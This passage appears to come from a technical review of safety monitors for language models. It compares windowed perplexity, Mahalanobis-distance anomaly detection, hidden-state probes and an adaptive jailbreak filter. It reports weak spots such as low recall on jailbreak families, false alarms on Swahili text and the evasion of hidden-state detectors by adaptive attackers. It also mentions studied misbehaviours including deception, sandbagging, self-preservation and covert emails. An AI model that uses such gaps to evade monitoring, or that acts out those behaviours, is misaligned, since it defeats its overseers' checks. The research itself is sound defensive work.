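Averaging over short windows and taking the highest result avoids the dilution. If the five odd tokens are close together, one window of ten tokens contains all of them and has a perplexity of about 58, regardless of the conversation's length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to hidden representations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One of its detectors takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the maximum, because harmful content may fill only a small part of a long prompt.

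Perplexity is still a poor detector of fluent text when it is computed over windows. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested windowed perplexity on twelve families of jailbreak prompts and four chat models, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of real users' prompts. The method caught every prompt of one family on three of the models, but averaged over all the families it caught only 12% to 25%, depending on the model.

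### Differences that the classifier does not use

Feng and colleagues projected the representations from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen classifier onto their main directions of variation to find out when Mahalanobis distance helps. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line, which they call the safe–unsafe axis. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay along this line, and Mahalanobis distance improved their detection relatively little. The relative improvement was largest for conversations with tool deception or insecure code, which lay far from the line.

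Suppose the classifier's score is the first of two coordinates, and safe conversations are centred on (0, 0) with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A sycophantic conversation at (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9, but the classifier already gives it a high score. Insecure code at (0, 2) gets the same classifier score as a typical safe conversation, so it can be detected only by its squared distance of 16.

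"Largest" here refers to relative improvement, which is infinite whenever the classifier alone catches nothing. On insecure code, distance raised the large Qwen model's recall from 0% to 3.2%. The biggest gains in percentage points were on jailbreaks (from 32.0% to 54.2%) and scheming (from 24.8% to 43.4%). The projection also leaves out thousands of other directions in which conversations can differ.

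Many of the new conversations landed among familiar ones in the projection. Feng and colleagues attribute this to training, which can make a network merge texts whose differences do not affect its labels, as happens in fine-tuned topic classifiers. Even so, the classifier's own representations worked better for measuring distance than a pretrained model's. With the last token's vector, combining the classifier with distance gave an average recall of 44.8% using the classifier's representations and 39.4% using the pretrained model's.

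This advantage exists only at the last token, where training attaches the output layer. Averaging over all tokens instead gave 39.3% for both networks, barely more than the classifier's 38.8% without any distance. The last token seems to have been chosen for its recall on the new kinds of misbehaviour. If so, 44.8% is a little too high.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

An anomaly detector flags unfamiliar text even when it is harmless. Feng and colleagues tested this by translating safe conversations into Swahili and keeping the threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The classifier alone flagged none of the translations, the classifier with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the classifier with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%.

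If 2% of an assistant's users wrote in Swahili, 100,000 safe conversations would produce about 1,970 false alarms from those users and about 980 from everyone else. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the bell curve cut the false-alarm rate for Swahili to 7.6%, while recall on the unsafe test sets stayed at 44.8%.

Twenty examples can have such a large effect because the squared distance divides by the variance in each direction. Suppose safe conversations have a variance of only 0.01 in one direction, and Swahili ones lie 10 units away along it. This adds $10^2/0.01 = 10{,}000$ to their squared distance. If 20 of about 10,000 fitting examples are in Swahili, they raise the variance by about $0.002 \times 10^2 = 0.2$, and the contribution falls to roughly $10^2/0.21 \approx 480$. A typical squared distance in Gemma 2 9B, whose vectors have 3,584 coordinates, is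 about 3,600. The distance of the Swahili conversations therefore falls from about 117 to about 64, compared with about 60 for a typical safe conversation.

The remaining 7.6% is several times the intended rate, and the operator has to notice each new kind of harmless text and collect examples of it. Adding examples of harmless Swahili also makes harmful Swahili conversations look less unusual. Recall did not change, but this does not rule out the problem, because the unsafe test sets were not translations.

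*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result about languages. It describes each text by its position relative to its nearest neighbours in safe English text, using three embedding models, and fits a one-class SVM to those descriptions. Without any examples of harm, the SVM detected toxic text in 14 languages with AUROCs between 97.7% and 98.2%. But the normal texts in this test came from the paper's own corpus of safe prompts, while the toxic ones were in the 14 languages, so a detector that flagged everything written in German would do very well on the German test. The high scores therefore don't rule out the problem that Feng and colleagues found.

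False alarms were more common when safe texts were harder to distinguish from harmful ones. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that look risky, Ganguly and colleagues' method flagged 25% of safe prompts when set to catch 95% of harmful ones, compared with 2% on a benchmark of offensive posts.

Ordinary English traffic can cause the same problem. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. In 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chat model, those thresholds flagged more than 5% of a collection of prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, which compares each prompt's hidden representations with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts, flagged 12% to 27% of another collection of real prompts. The 1% false-alarm rate in MOOD likewise applies to safe conversations that resemble the training data, so an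 operator should expect a higher rate in use.

When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds on real prompts to a 1% false positive rate, no detector based on internal signals caught more than 41.6% of jailbreak prompts on average, although AUROCs were as high as 96.2%. On one family of jailbreak prompts, MTK caught 11.4% at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of real users' prompts, and 100% at a lower threshold that flagged 7.6%, because nearly all of the family's scores were just below the first threshold. They tested only published prompts that nobody had adapted to the detectors, and note that attackers who do adapt their prompts can evade detectors that use hidden states.

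### Probes trained on examples of misbehaviour

A supervised probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden representations as input and learns from labelled examples. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the representation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Unlike a one-class method, a supervised probe needs examples of what it should detect.

*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* (Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks misbehaviour such as deception, deliberate underperformance and self-preservation into 18 finer "indicators" in a model's thinking. It trains linear probes on generated conversations to detect these indicators. Across five kinds of misbehaviour, the probes had an AUROC of 93.5% on benchmarks outside the training data, about as good as a strong language model acting as judge, and raised few false alarms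 on harmless conversations.

That figure is not comparable with the recall in MOOD, as MTK's results show. The novelty also seems different, since the test conversations come from new sources, while MOOD withholds whole kinds of misbehaviour. The indicators may still help detect a new kind of misbehaviour if it shares a step with a known one. For example, sending an email without the user's knowledge involves concealment, but accidentally writing insecure code probably doesn't.

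*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* gives another reason to use hidden representations. The experiments used open models that write out their reasoning before answering. A linear probe on the representations of that reasoning predicted unsafe final answers significantly better than human readers or any other method that used only the text.

However, a probe can succeed by recognising the situation instead of the misbehaviour. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, tested whether internal signals could warn of a harmful action before a model takes it. One signal separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from the original with an AUROC of 100%, but it stayed below its threshold in all 342 test cases in which the model continued unsafe behaviour begun in the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the representations revealed the subject of the prompt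 almost perfectly, at 99.9%, but the best predictor of the model's later behaviour reached 80.1% accuracy, only 5.1 points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject gave no improvement on another in five of six pairings.

Kramár and colleagues found a similar weakness in probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. Probes trained on short prompts generalized badly to long ones, and training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much. Better ways of pooling the tokens fixed much of this problem, but gaps remained on jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations.

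They also combine a probe with a larger model, using two thresholds instead of the weighted sum in MOOD. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the higher one. A full language model decides the cases in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. In a separate result, a similar combination did better than the language model alone at roughly one fiftieth of its cost.

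This arrangement runs the compute-heavy check when the probe is uncertain, which may not be when the input is new. A classifier that catches none of the insecure code in MOOD scores that code like safe conversations, so a cascade would let most of it pass without a second check. The cascade could instead use an anomaly score to choose which conversations get the second check, but it would then also select the harmless Swahili ones.

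### A filter that learns from what it flags

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, use the anomaly score to decide when to update a safety filter. They developed the method with Transurban, a toll road company whose customer-service assistant answers questions about accounts and invoices. The filter is a classifier built on GPT-2 and trained on about 19,000 safe and unsafe prompts. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new prompt to the average of the safe prompts or the average of the unsafe prompts, whichever is nearer. If that distance is above the 99th percentile of distances in the training data, the filter marks the prompt as new, which triggers a small update to its parameters.

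On 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, the distance detected 95.5% of the jailbreaks with 96.8% precision (an F1 score of 96.1%). The filter reached its best rate of blocking a new type of jailbreak after a median of two single-prompt updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard, a much larger safety classifier from Meta. Its F1 score on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts stayed at about 85%, so it forgot little of its earlier training.

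However, Yang and colleagues used about 17,000 known jailbreak prompts as examples of outliers during training, with an extra loss term that pushed the energy scores of ordinary prompts and jailbreaks apart. A similar use of outlier text also helped a lot in translation. They had also limited the ordinary training prompts to 100 characters. Many jailbreaks are longer, so length probably accounts for part of the high score.

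The precision depends on the share of attacks in the test set, which is more than half. With a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8%, the filter must have wrongly marked about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts (3.5%) as new. If one prompt in a thousand were a new kind of attack, fewer than 3% of the filter's updates would come from attacks.

The experiment updated the filter only with jailbreaks that the distance had correctly marked, so it did not test the effect of updating on harmless prompts marked by mistake. If every marked prompt were labelled unsafe, a few questions in Swahili could teach the filter to block the language. Somebody has to label the marked prompts first, and the label determines whether the filter learns to block the new kind of prompt or to accept it, as with the 20 Swahili conversations.

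Adding examples of one kind of misbehaviour can also change how well a detector catches other kinds. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling one family of jailbreaks that MTK usually missed, and reset the threshold. On Vicuna, an open chat model, recall on that family rose from 1% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 56% to 49%. On Mistral, recall on that family fell from 44% to 32%, and average recall on the others fell from 47% to 10%.
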